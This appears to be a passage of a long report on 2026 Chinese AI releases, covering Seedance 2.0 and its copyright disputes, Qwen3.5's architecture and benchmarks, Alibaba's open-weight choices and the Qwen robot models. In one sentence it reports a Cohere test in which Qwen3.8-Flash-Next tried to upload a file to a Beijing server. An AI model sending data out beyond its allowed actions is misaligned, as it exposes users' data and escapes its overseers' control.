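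The public votes on Arena are more useful than ByteDance's own scores, because a company that designs the test and picks the judges can easily end up favouring its own model. Visitors to the site see two clips from unnamed models and choose the better one. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 led the ranking for video from text with 1,450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 79-point gap means people would prefer Seedance's clip about 61% of the time. For video that starts from an image, its lead was 29 points, or about 54%. Both leads are smaller than ByteDance's scores suggest.

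Seedance's lead narrowed after Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 appeared in early April and came within 16 points of it on Arena's text-to-video ranking. HappyHorse-1.0 also ranked first in three of four categories on another site, Artificial Analysis.

In its launch post, ByteDance admitted unstable details, occasional distorted sound, trouble keeping several characters consistent, and mistakes in written text and complicated edits. The April report also lists slightly deformed bodies, implausible motion in unusual situations, and lips that don't match the words when several people speak.

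### From viral clips to Hollywood's lawyers

The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted the best-known clip on 11 February. It shows Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and Robinson said it took a two-line prompt. Elon Musk praised the model on X. Feng Ji, who runs the Chinese game developer Game Science, said the childhood of AI-generated content was over. Global Times wrote of a "Sputnik" moment bigger than DeepSeek's.

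Investors reacted before the official launch. COL Group and IReader, two online-reading companies, rose by the daily limit on 9 February and kept rising on the 10th, according to the digest on Caixin's page. Asia Society puts the largest gains among Chinese AI shares at 20%. Alibaba announced RynnBrain on the second day of this rally, which was a response to another company's video model.

Many of the excited claims were about cost. One user reportedly made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, about $45, or 38 cents per second. That is believable, since an outside provider later charged 30 cents per second for the model. Another creator claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents, which would buy about a third of a second of video at that later price.

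The first complaint was about privacy. The tech blogger Pan Tianhong uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced a clip in which he sounded like himself. In another test, it seemed to show parts of his company's building that were not in the picture he uploaded. Both results suggested that ByteDance had trained the model on his published videos, although the company has not said what it used. Asia Society reports that ByteDance suspended uploads of real faces, while ChinaTalk reports that it suspended some voice features.

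Within days of Seedance 2.0's launch, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures had sent ByteDance letters complaining of copyright infringement and demanding that it stop. Disney called the model's use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", ArcaMax reported. Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had chosen to train on its films. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that ByteDance had promised better safeguards by then. The MPA replied that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave the company a week to list specific steps.

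Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) points out that before ByteDance launched its generator, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all let theirs draw famous characters when first released. But American politicians had additional reasons to be suspicious of a Chinese company. On 17 March, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, told ByteDance to shut the model down. In their letter, which Blackburn's office published, they called the company's promises of safeguards a delaying tactic.

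ByteDance instead released Seedance 2.0 more widely. In spring 2026 it added the model to its video editor CapCut for paying users in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Japan, parts of Europe and the United States. CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users. Its version of the model adds an invisible watermark to clips and rejects images of real faces or copyrighted characters. The Batch could not establish whether the same protections applied when people used the model through other companies' services. OpenAI was leaving the market at the same time. In March it had announced that it would end Sora, which reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 daily users.

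The dispute with the MPA ended in an agreement on 17 August. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as a commitment to stronger copyright safeguards on Seedance and on ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. The published statements contain few details. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces a version in which both sides promise to keep working on "guardrails" and neither mentions payment, a licence or the films that the studios say ByteDance trained on. The agreement seems to settle what users may generate, but not what ByteDance may train its models on.

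A court may decide that second question in another case. A group of YouTube creators is suing ByteDance in California for allegedly scraping millions of their videos to train its video generators. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in early October. According to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026), the models at issue include MagicVideo, a different ByteDance model.

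Despite the quarrel, Seedance's revenue from customers outside China grew nearly fivefold in the six months to November, reaching half of its total revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). Both figures come from a report in the Chinese business publication 36Kr, which gives no monetary amounts and attributes the growth figure to a person close to ByteDance's cloud business. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026), credits the growth to the MPA agreement and an August deal that lets TikTok creators use characters and clips from hundreds of Disney titles. Those deals can explain only part of the growth, because the six months began around May, well before either deal, when the CapCut release had just made the model available in many more countries.

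ByteDance has since replaced the model with Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July. The new version generates up to 30 seconds at a time and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Version 3.0 may follow in late December. The filmmaker Junie Lau gave that date in a social media post, and ByteDance had not confirmed it when TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) appeared.

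### Video generators as world models

Some commentators connect video models with robots. In *Cinematic Sovereignty*, Asia Society calls Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 "early world model engines". To make a convincing clip of a mug falling into a sink, a model has to predict how the mug falls, and a robot planner could use the same ability to predict what will happen if the robot lets go of something. DAMO's RynnVLA-001 showed that a similar approach can work, since learning to predict video of people's hands made it much better at controlling a robot arm.

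However, the features Asia Society lists in support are coherent scenes, consistent characters, the ability to follow directions and built-in sound. These matter to film-makers, and the essay is about Hollywood's influence, not robots. A robot's world model has to predict how a particular action, such as moving the gripper 4 centimetres to the left, will change the scene in front of the camera. Seedance instead generates a clip to match a description of the result. If the prompt asks for a hand lifting a wet mug, a clip in which the mug stays in the hand meets the request even if a real mug would have slipped.

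ByteDance's scores also give little support to the idea that physics is the model's greatest strength. The judges rated motion in 30 categories of text prompt, and Seedance's scores for "physical feedback" (3.46) and "physical phenomena" (3.38) were among its five lowest. Both were still the highest of any model in the test, and version 1.5 had scored only 1.69 for physical feedback. But the judges were rating how the motion looked, and people are easily satisfied by water that splashes in roughly the right way, whereas a robot has to predict where a mug will end up.

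There is no direct evidence that ByteDance uses Seedance for robots. In the April report, the company lists advertising, film and television effects, game animation and commentary videos as uses. The report's closest link to robotics is a promise to work on "accurate modeling of real-world dynamics", which ByteDance says should help creators. ByteDance's Seed group works on both video and robots, so a future link is plausible.

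### Which launches competed

The word "wave" describes the timing of the releases better than it describes the market. Seedance and Kling were clearly rivals, since they do the same job for the same advertisers and film-makers. There was already money in that work, as Kling had earned over $20 million in December alone.

GLM-5 and M2.5, released on the same day, also competed with each other for customers who want a model that writes software and works on its own for long periods. Zhipu was confident enough of demand to raise the price of its coding subscription by 30% just before the launch. MiniMax instead advertised an hour of M2.5 for $1, which buys 360,000 tokens at 100 per second. Three days later, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 with a competing coding model, which it built into TRAE, its own programming software. Doubao also competed with Alibaba's Qwen app for ordinary users, and Qwen3.5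 was due two days later.

RynnBrain was not part of any of these contests, because its users are robot developers, who would not choose a video generator or a chatbot instead. The only launch of the week that overlapped with it was DM0, which Dexmal trained on internet data and recordings of driving, navigation and robots at work. DAMO may simply have wanted to finish RynnBrain before the holiday break. The holiday audience does not explain the timing, because few people have a robot at home to run it on.

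The press paid RynnBrain much less attention than the chat and video models. CNBC included it in a round-up with the ByteDance and Kuaishou models, as Hwang reported for the Korean site Digital Today. ChinaTalk gave it a few sentences and Seedance most of a section. Even within robotics, the robots themselves drew a bigger audience. Humanoids from Unitree, Galbot, MagicLab and Noetix performed in the New Year's Eve television gala, where Unitree's did backflips and kung fu. Searches for robots on the shopping site JD.com reportedly rose by 300% from the month before, and the companies' robots sold out within minutes.

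Baptista's list for Reuters is the clearest sign of how little RynnBrain stood out. The list covers nine companies and includes DM0, from a start-up that few readers would have heard of, but its Alibaba entry covers the shopping coupons and the coming release of Qwen3.5 without mentioning RynnBrain.

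## Qwen3.5 and its place in Alibaba's plans

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026, six days after RynnBrain. It is a general VLM from the Qwen team, aimed mainly at agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using software and tools. Anyone can download the open version, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also sells access to a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, which comes with web search and other tools. Plus accepts a million tokens by default, while the open version handles about 262,000 unless developers extend it.

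Alibaba uses the name Qwen3.5-Plus inconsistently. Alibaba (2026), the company statement, gives it as another name for the open model, while Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the Qwen team's launch post, uses it only for the hosted service. Most likely the open model and the hosted service run the same network, and customers pay for the servers, the tools and the longer input. That would fit Eddie Wu's plan to give away models and earn money from the cloud.

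### Making long inputs cheaper

Qwen3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. It uses 17 billion of them, or about 4%, for each token, compared with 10% in RynnBrain-30B-A3B. According to design figures collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis, each layer contains 512 small networks called experts. The model selects ten of them for each token, and one more always runs. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes. A model that large needs a data centre, so it could only control a robot over a network.

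Qwen3.5 also saves computation in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Full attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones. The model has to store numbers for each token, and an input twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Of Qwen3.5's 60 layers, 45 use a cheaper method called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a table of fixed size, S. For each token, the layer computes a key k (scaled to length 1), a value v, and two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. It then updates the table:

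S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old table survives, and αSk is what the faded table returns for this key. The layer subtracts that from the new value and uses β to decide how much of the difference to correct. Suppose a key stood for the position of the left mug and the table held "in the sink". When a new frame shows the mug on the rack, an update with β = 1 replaces the old value completely. (Real keys and values are lists of numbers that the model learns, and they rarely have such a clear meaning.)

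By SemiAnalysis's figures, the tables in the 45 layers hold about 47 million numbers, regardless of input length. A full-attention layer stores 1,024 numbers for every token. With an input of 262,144 tokens, the 15 full-attention layers store about 4 billion numbers, whereas 60 such layers would store about 16 billion. The model still needs some full attention because a table of fixed size loses detail. Every fourth layer uses full attention and can access any single token, such as one from the only frame that showed the drying rack.

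Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 generates tokens 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max when the input has 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast at 256,000. Some of that gain comes from size, because Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, is a closer match. Qwen3.5 was 3.5 times as fast as that model at 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000. The new attention design should produce a lead that grows with input length in this way. However, these figures measure throughput, which usually counts a server's output for many users at once, so a robot waiting for one answer may gain less.

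### Learning from text and images together

The Qwen team made Qwen3-VL by connecting a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text, then training the two together. Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder, but its main training mixed text, images and video from an early stage, an approach the team calls "early text-vision fusion". Alibaba Cloud reports that this ran almost as fast as training on text alone.

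The new model scored higher than the largest Qwen3-VL on nearly every visual test in the launch post. These are the results closest to robots and screens:

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Questions about robot scenes | 67.5 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described place | 73.6 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| EmbSpatial | Spatial relations | 84.5 | 84.3 | 61.2 |
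| LVBench | Questions about long videos | 75.5 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| ScreenSpot Pro | Finding controls on a screen | 65.6 | 62.0 | 72.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Completing tasks on a computer | 62.2 | 38.1 | – |
| AndroidWorld | Completing tasks on a phone | 66.8 | 63.7 | – |

The gains were large on ERQA and long videos but small on tests of pointing and spatial relations. Early fusion may have helped, but the team also used more data, a new architecture and much more reinforcement learning, and the post includes no experiment that separates their effects. SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published a formal technical report on Qwen3.5.

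RynnBrain-8B had scored 46.8 on ERQA and 59.2 on RefSpatial-Bench. A general model with no special robot training beat it on both, though that model had about 50 times as many parameters.

### Alibaba's claims and outside scores

Alibaba said Qwen3.5 costs about 60% less to use than its predecessor, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba launches Qwen 3.5 built for the “agentic AI era”* (2026). It is unclear which earlier model this refers to. *Inside Qwen3.5*, by Fun with Large Models, gives launch prices of 0.8 yuan (about 11 cents) per million input tokens and 4.8 yuan per million output tokens, roughly an eighteenth of the price of Gemini 3 Pro. Prices per token can be misleading, though, because one model may use many more tokens than another for the same task.

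Alibaba's own tables support its claim that Qwen3.5 matches the much larger Qwen3-Max. Of 40 language tests, Qwen3.5 beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max on 28, tied on three and lost on nine. The losses included all five tests that Alibaba groups under reasoning, which cover competition mathematics and programming. The tables give less support to Alibaba's claim that the model rivals leading frontier models. Compared with Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and three American models, Qwen3.5 had the best score on only four of the 40 tests.

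Outside scores also put Qwen3.5 below the top models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index. Its *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists a score of 147 for the hosted version, which ranked 13th of 158 models at its release. Zhipu's GLM-5, released five days earlier, scored the same, and an open Alibaba model from July 2025 scored 143. By late November 2026, Qwen3.5-Plus had dropped to joint 83rd of 242, and the best model scored 173.

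SemiAnalysis reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.5 third among open-weight models at launch. On its test of office-style work by agents, Artificial Analysis rated Qwen3.5 at 1,221 and the older Qwen3-235B at 860. On the usual scale for such ratings, Qwen3.5 would win about 89% of direct comparisons with the older model. This outside evidence supports Alibaba's claim of progress on agents.

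### Acting on phones and computers

Alibaba describes Qwen3.5 as a "visual agent" that can operate phones and computers. Software sends the model a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as clicking a specific point or typing text. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. BestHub's *Qwen3.5 Deep Dive* lists filling in forms and coordinating several apps among the launch demonstrations.

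On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen3.5 gained 24.1 points over Qwen3-VL but still trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 66.3. On ScreenSpot Pro, it gained only 3.6 points. Much of the improvement in computer use therefore probably came from choosing the right series of actions, not from finding buttons more accurately. This fits the team's explanation that most of the post-training gains came from reinforcement learning on more and harder tasks.

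A robot's planner works in a similar loop, so skills such as pointing to the right thing, choosing the next step and noticing a failure could carry over from screens to robots.

Learning to click on a screen does not prepare a model for the physical part of a robot's job. A click lands exactly where the model puts it, but a robot has to convert a point in an image into a position in space, and its hand may still miss. The robot also has to judge how hard to grip so that it does not drop a wet mug or break a thin glass, which a model cannot learn from screenshots.

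Most programs also wait for a model to finish reasoning, but a mug slipping from a robot's grip keeps falling. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, even the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reasoned too slowly to control a robotic hand.

Mistakes on a screen are often easy to undo, but not always. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Cohere in which a later open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere had isolated the test from the outside world, but without that isolation nobody could have taken the file back.

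This difference also affects training. Developers can run thousands of virtual computers at once and reset each one after a failure, which makes large-scale reinforcement learning practical. A physical robot works in real time, and a person has to clean up when it breaks something. Robot simulators can also be reset, but their physics is only approximate.

### How Qwen3.5 relates to RynnBrain

The first RynnBrain was built on Qwen3-VL, not Qwen3.5. Liu still called Qwen3-VL Alibaba's latest vision-language model when RynnBrain came out. RynnBrain and Qwen3.5 also came from different teams.

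In February, Alibaba did not present Qwen3.5 and RynnBrain as parts of one project, or give robots as a reason for releasing Qwen3.5. Its statement on Qwen3.5 mentions phones, computers and the Winter Olympics, but neither robots nor RynnBrain. The launch post comes closest to mentioning robots. In its section on future work, the Qwen team lists "embodied interfaces for real-world interaction" among the things agents still need. BestHub's summary of the demonstrations gives robot navigation as a use for the model's spatial skills, but describes no test on a robot.

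The smaller versions mattered more for robots. Qwen's release list dates the 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B models to 24 February, and the 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B models to 2 March. The 9B model is strong for its size, scoring 82.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 80.8 for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B in Qwen's published results. DAMO later used the 9B and 122B-A10B models as bases for RynnBrain 1.1, according to Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B*.

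### Which later models stayed open

Alibaba released four more generations of Qwen models by December 2026. It kept publishing smaller models, but usually kept the largest for paying customers.

| Generation | Flagship | Flagship's weights | Smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open | Seven, from 0.8B to 122B-A10B |
| Qwen3.6, April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed | 35B-A3B and 27B |
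| Qwen3.7, May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | None on Qwen's list |
| Qwen3.8, August | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, but without vision | 27B and Flash-Next |
| Qwen4, November | Qwen4-Max | Closed | 35B-A3B |

LabIndex identifies Qwen3.6-Plus as the closed flagship before Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba presented Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May alongside new chips and cloud services, as part of a plan to become China's "AI factory", according to Shen's *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips*. Customers could use the model only through Alibaba's cloud.

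Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and published the weights nine days later. This was an apparent change of policy, as it had not released the weights of a Max model before. Qwen's model card describes the download as text-only, while the hosted version also accepts images. A robot developer who downloaded the 2.4 trillion parameters would therefore get a model that cannot process camera images. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the weights came under a custom licence instead of Apache 2.0.

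Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and its flagship was again closed. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were closed too, so Qwen3.8-Max was the exception among the Max models, although Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen4-Max again has 2.4 trillion parameters and builds on the Qwen3.5 design. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 박정환 (2026) explains that every fourth layer now selects only the relevant blocks of earlier text instead of comparing each token with all the others. In the launch post, Alibaba promised smaller open models but gave no sizes or dates.

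The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, arrived on 4 December. It accepts text, images and video, and more than a million tokens at a time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It has an Apache 2.0 licence. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than any other model with under 150 billion parameters, and that it can run in 18 gigabytes of memory. It would therefore fit on a good desktop graphics card, and perhaps on a robot's onboard computer.

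Alibaba seems to treat openness as a business decision for each release, not as a commitment to publish its best work. This matters less to robot developers than to companies that want the strongest chatbot, because the closed flagships are far too large to run on a robot. Developers can keep using the models they already have, since Alibaba cannot withdraw an Apache 2.0 licence from anyone who follows its terms. But they have no guarantee that the next model of a useful size will be open, or that its download will include vision.

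## Robot models from the Qwen team, Amap and Ant Group

On 16 June 2026, four months after RynnBrain came out, the Qwen team released three robot models of its own. Qwen-RobotNav steers robots and cars, Qwen-RobotManip controls robot arms and hands, and Qwen-RobotWorld predicts video of what an action will do. Lin Junyang, who had announced Qwen's robotics team in October 2025, is among Qwen-RobotNav's core contributors.

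The June release was the Qwen team's first robotics suite, but DAMO had already released a VLM, a VLA and connecting software together in August 2025, and the seven RynnBrain models in February. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen Robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) called the June release a robotics suite, and some reports called it Alibaba's first, probably in part because Qwen is much the better-known name. The June models RobotNav and RobotManip also output movements directly, whereas most of the RynnBrain models DAMO released output words and coordinates for other software to act on.

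### Navigation with an adjustable memory

The Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes one model for five tasks: following directions, reaching a given point, finding an object, following a person and driving a car. Like DAMO, the team started from Qwen3-VL. For every task, the model outputs eight waypoints, each with two ground coordinates and a heading. A small added network computes all 24 numbers at once. RynnBrain-Nav, by contrast, chooses one of four fixed moves at a time.

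The five tasks need different kinds of memory. A robot following directions may need a landmark that it passed dozens of steps ago, but one following a person needs mainly the last few frames. RobotNav therefore has settings that control how much detail the model gets from each past image. With T frames numbered from 0, frame t has the weight

ω(t) = exp(γ × t / (T − 1))

The software multiplies this by a weight for each camera, usually highest for the front one. It then divides a budget of 2,048 to 4,096 visual tokens among the images in proportion to the results, with a minimum and a maximum for each image. Suppose one camera supplies three frames, there are 300 tokens to share, and γ is 2. The weights are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the frames get about 27, 73 and 200 tokens, ignoring the limits. If γ were 0, each would get 100. The team varied the settings at random during training, so the settings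 can change in the middle of a task.

A larger model can make those changes. In the team's full system, Qwen3.6-Plus acts as a planner and calls RobotNav for one sub-goal at a time. If the user wants a mug, the planner might first request an object search that covers the whole history. Once a mug is in view, it might request a short approach based on recent frames. After each call, the software saves a brief record of what the robot searched and saw, along with the key frame numbers. A notebook keeps lasting conclusions, such as that the kitchen has no mug, and the planner can look up old images. RynnBrain has no such store, and neither does RobotNav itself, because the store is part of the surrounding software.

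The training set has 15.6 million samples, 85% of them routes and the rest questions about images and navigation. Most of the routes for indoor robots come from simulators. Another 40,000 samples come from five-second clips of walking through homes, shops and streets, which the team made with a video generator. A second model estimated the camera's path in each clip, and filters removed clips with impossible motion. This is a more direct use of video generation for robots than any ByteDance has described for Seedance.

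RobotNav and RynnBrain-Nav were tested on the same tasks, which involved following directions in simulated buildings. Both reports list the same scores for StreamVLN, an outside model, which suggests that the test set-ups match.

| Model | Cameras | R2R: came close enough to the goal | R2R: stopped there | RxR: stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | One | 71.6% | 58.6% | 56.1% |
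| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | One | 72.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | Four | 78.5% | 72.1% | 76.5% |

On R2R, with one camera, RobotNav reached the goal only slightly more often than RynnBrain-Nav, but it was better at stopping there. On RxR, where the directions are longer, its success rate was 17 points higher. Both models started from Qwen3-VL-8B, so the gain came from what the Qwen team did afterwards. RobotNav had a different output format, adjustable memory and more training data for this kind of task (5.6 million samples against about 750,000), and it is unclear how much each change contributed.

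RobotNav's driving results are much weaker than its headline score suggests. RobotNav-4B scored 91.4 on NAVSIM, a driving test, ahead of every other model in the comparison, but the team had given it the car's true path over the previous three frames. Without that, it scored 79.5, below most of the specialised driving models. On AlpaSim, a simulator in which the model's decisions determine what happens next, RobotNav-8B left the road in 27% of 920 scenarios and had close encounters that were its fault in 22%. Its overall score was 0.17, against 0.72 for Alpamayo-R1-10B, an NVIDIA driving model. RobotNav had no training in that simulator, whereas the Alpamayo models were, according to the report, designed for this setting.

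### One action format for many robots

Recordings from different robots describe movement in incompatible ways. One may list the angles of seven joints, another the position of a gripper, and a third the joints of two many-fingered hands. If developers combine the recordings as they are, a model may use its capacity to learn the differences in format instead of how to pick things up.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) sets out a common format of 80 numbers. Each of two arms has 29: seven for its joints, nine for the position and orientation of the hand, one for a gripper and twelve for finger joints. The other 22 are spare and can be used for a moving base, for example. A single Franka arm with a gripper fills 17 of the 80, and training ignores the empty ones.

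The same movement can still have different numbers. Suppose two robots face each other across a table, and each moves a mug 4 centimetres towards the rack at one end. The rack is on one robot's right and the other's left, so measured from their own bases, one movement is +4 and the other −4. RobotManip measures the movement from the camera's point of view instead. If both recordings come from a camera on the same side of the table, both movements have the same sign, and they match what the model sees in the image. In mathematical terms, let R be the rotation from the hand's axes to the camera's. A shift t and a turn Q, measured in the hand's axes, become

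t′ = R t and Q′ = R Q Rᵀ

where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The drawback is that the software needs the exact position and angle of each camera, both in training and in use. Where these are missing, the model falls back on movements relative to the robot's base.

RobotManip uses Qwen3.5-4B to process the images and the instruction. A separate ten-layer network then generates the action chunk in four flow-matching steps. DAMO had instead made RynnBrain-2B generate the movements itself.

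Only about a fifth of the more than 38,100 hours of training data shows real robots at work. About 24,800 hours are human videos in which software has replaced the hands with robot arms. The software produced these from 1,933 hours of original video by converting it for up to 15 different pairs of arms. Robot recordings make up about 11,400 hours, including 3,600 from simulation.

To convert a video, the software places the gripper halfway between the thumb and a point near the tips of the index and middle fingers, and opens it to the distance between the two. It then erases the hand, looks for a base position from which the robot could reach everything, and draws the robot into the scene. People move faster than remote-controlled robots, so the team slowed the movements by a factor of about 1.7 to 4.

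These converted videos make up nearly two-thirds of the hours, but they improved measured performance only modestly. On a hard simulated test, a version trained on robot data alone succeeded 54.7% of the time. Adding the original human videos raised the success rate to 55.0%, and adding the converted ones instead raised it to 58.7%.

General images and text made up only a tenth of the training mix but helped more. When the team left them out, success fell from 62.6% to 54.4% on the same kind of test and from 71.6% to 64.6% at following unfamiliar instructions. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training on movements alone weakens abilities a robot needs.

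The Qwen team also showed that some popular robot benchmarks are poor measures of the effect of robot pre-training. A version of RobotManip without this pre-training did almost as well as the full model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The full model's lead grew when the test conditions differed from those in the final stage of training.

| Test | RobotManip | Without robot pre-training | π0.5 |
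|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed conditions | 89.0% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| RoboTwin, several changes at once | 62.6% | 22.6% | 47.9% |
| RoboTwin-IF, unfamiliar wording | 72.2% | – | 49.6% |
| RoboTwin-XE, unfamiliar robots | 23.9% | – | 9.2% |

In the third test, models trained only on tidy scenes with a white background faced random backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights all at once. The last two tests are the Qwen team's own. In RoboTwin-XE, models trained on one two-armed robot had to control three others. RobotManip succeeded in 42.9% of attempts on the most similar robot but only 5.9% on a Franka arm. The common format helps, but the model cannot yet control every robot without first training on it.

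RobotManip also outperformed π0.5 in tests on real robots. After training on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from a two-armed robot, RobotManip succeeded in 31 of 35 trials of familiar tasks, and π0.5 in 15. With new objects, cluttered backgrounds or flashing coloured lights, RobotManip succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and π0.5 again in 15. The lead was smaller on another robot, for which the models had only 130 demonstrations of five tasks. RobotManip unscrewed a bottle cap in four of ten trials and π0.5 in two, and neither model inserted a screw in any trial.

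The team also tested the format itself by training a model on 6,000 demonstrations from the first robot and 130 from the second, then giving the second robot four tasks for which it had no demonstrations. The second robot succeeded in 55% of trials. The success rate was 7.5% without the common layout of the 80 numbers and 12.5% without the camera-based movements.

The best outside comparison is RoboChallenge, a public contest with 30 tasks on four kinds of robot, which the team entered under an anonymous name. RobotManip came first among models that handle all the tasks for a given robot, with an average success rate of 45%. DM0, which Dexmal had released on the same day as RynnBrain, averaged 37%, and π0.5 about 18%. But DM0 did better on the UR5 arm, and it opened a drawer in 90% of trials, while RobotManip never did. Of the five models in the report's table, only RobotManip poured fries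 onto a plate, a task that takes two arms, and it succeeded in just 30% of trials.

### Video from an instruction

Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model that takes an image of the current scene and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf", and generates a video of a robot carrying it out. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), the model has three parts. Qwen2.5-VL, with its weights unchanged, processes the instruction. A small network from Alibaba's Wan video generator compresses frames into a compact form and expands them again. The third part, a network with 20 billion parameters, turns noise into the compressed video, combining information from the instruction and the frames at each of its 60 layers.

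Using sentences as actions lets one model work with robots that have different controls. The team described 8.6 million video clips, of which 70% show robots, hands, cars or indoor navigation and the rest are general footage. The clips include more than 20 kinds of body, from single arms to humanoids. Each clip has a long description of the camera's viewpoint, the movements and their physical effects, and a short one that resembles an ordinary command. Training used both equally often, so the model can follow detailed or brief instructions.

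A sentence describing an action leaves out many of the details that determine whether the action works. For example, "Pick up the wet mug" could describe either a firm grip on the handle or a weak grip on the rim. RobotWorld therefore shares part of Seedance's limitation as a world model, although its training focuses on robots.

The team lists three uses: making training data for robots, testing robot models without a real robot, and suggesting plans. The four main benchmarks score the generated videos on qualities such as realistic motion, physical plausibility and agreement with the instruction, but do not directly measure any of the three uses.

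| Benchmark | RobotWorld | Best other model | RobotWorld's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMBench | 4.60 | 4.05 (LVP) | 1 |
| DreamGen Bench | 4.952 | 4.758 (LVP) | 1 |
| WorldModelBench | 8.99 | 9.27 (Wan2.6) | 3 |
| PBench | 0.804 | 0.827 (Veo 3) | 4 |

EWMBench has only 21 samples, so that lead is uncertain. DreamGen Bench uses Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether a video follows its instruction, and RobotWorld uses the same model to interpret instructions. This could favour RobotWorld if the same mistakes occur in both uses. On WorldModelBench, Alibaba's general video generator, Wan2.6, scored higher than RobotWorld. RobotWorld got perfect marks there for gravity, fluids and the conservation of mass, but so did Kling. These checks are coarse, and a video can pass them even if an object ends up in the wrong place.

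### Weights and trials

The Qwen team has been less open with these models than DAMO was with RynnBrain. The RobotManip report said there would be two versions, one that uses the robot's recent movements as context and one that does not, but the project's GitHub page later said there was no plan to release the weights of either RobotManip or RobotNav. The RobotWorld report links to a blog post but not to any code or weights. Other developers therefore cannot download the models to check the results.

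The reports describe trials by the team rather than use by customers. RobotNav guided a Unitree Go2 robot dog through an exhibition hall it had not seen before, from a mock living room to a medical room almost 22 metres away, and then guided it along the route in reverse. In another trial, a user asked a robot to check whether a green umbrella was still at a coffee shop. The planner used an Alibaba logo along the way to work out where the robot was, and the robot found the umbrella. Both trials are individual examples, reported without a success rate.

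Alibaba could earn money from closed robot models by renting them to robot makers through its cloud, without handing over the weights. RobotManip ran on a remote server and exchanged images and movements with the robot over Wi-Fi. To hide the delay, it computed the next sequence of movements while the robot was still carrying out the last one. RobotNav-4B averaged 196 milliseconds per decision on a remote server, including the network, and 204 on an NVIDIA computer carried by the robot. Robot makers renting the model would have to accept occasional long delays from the remote server, which matter when a robot is following someone.

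### Amap's ABot

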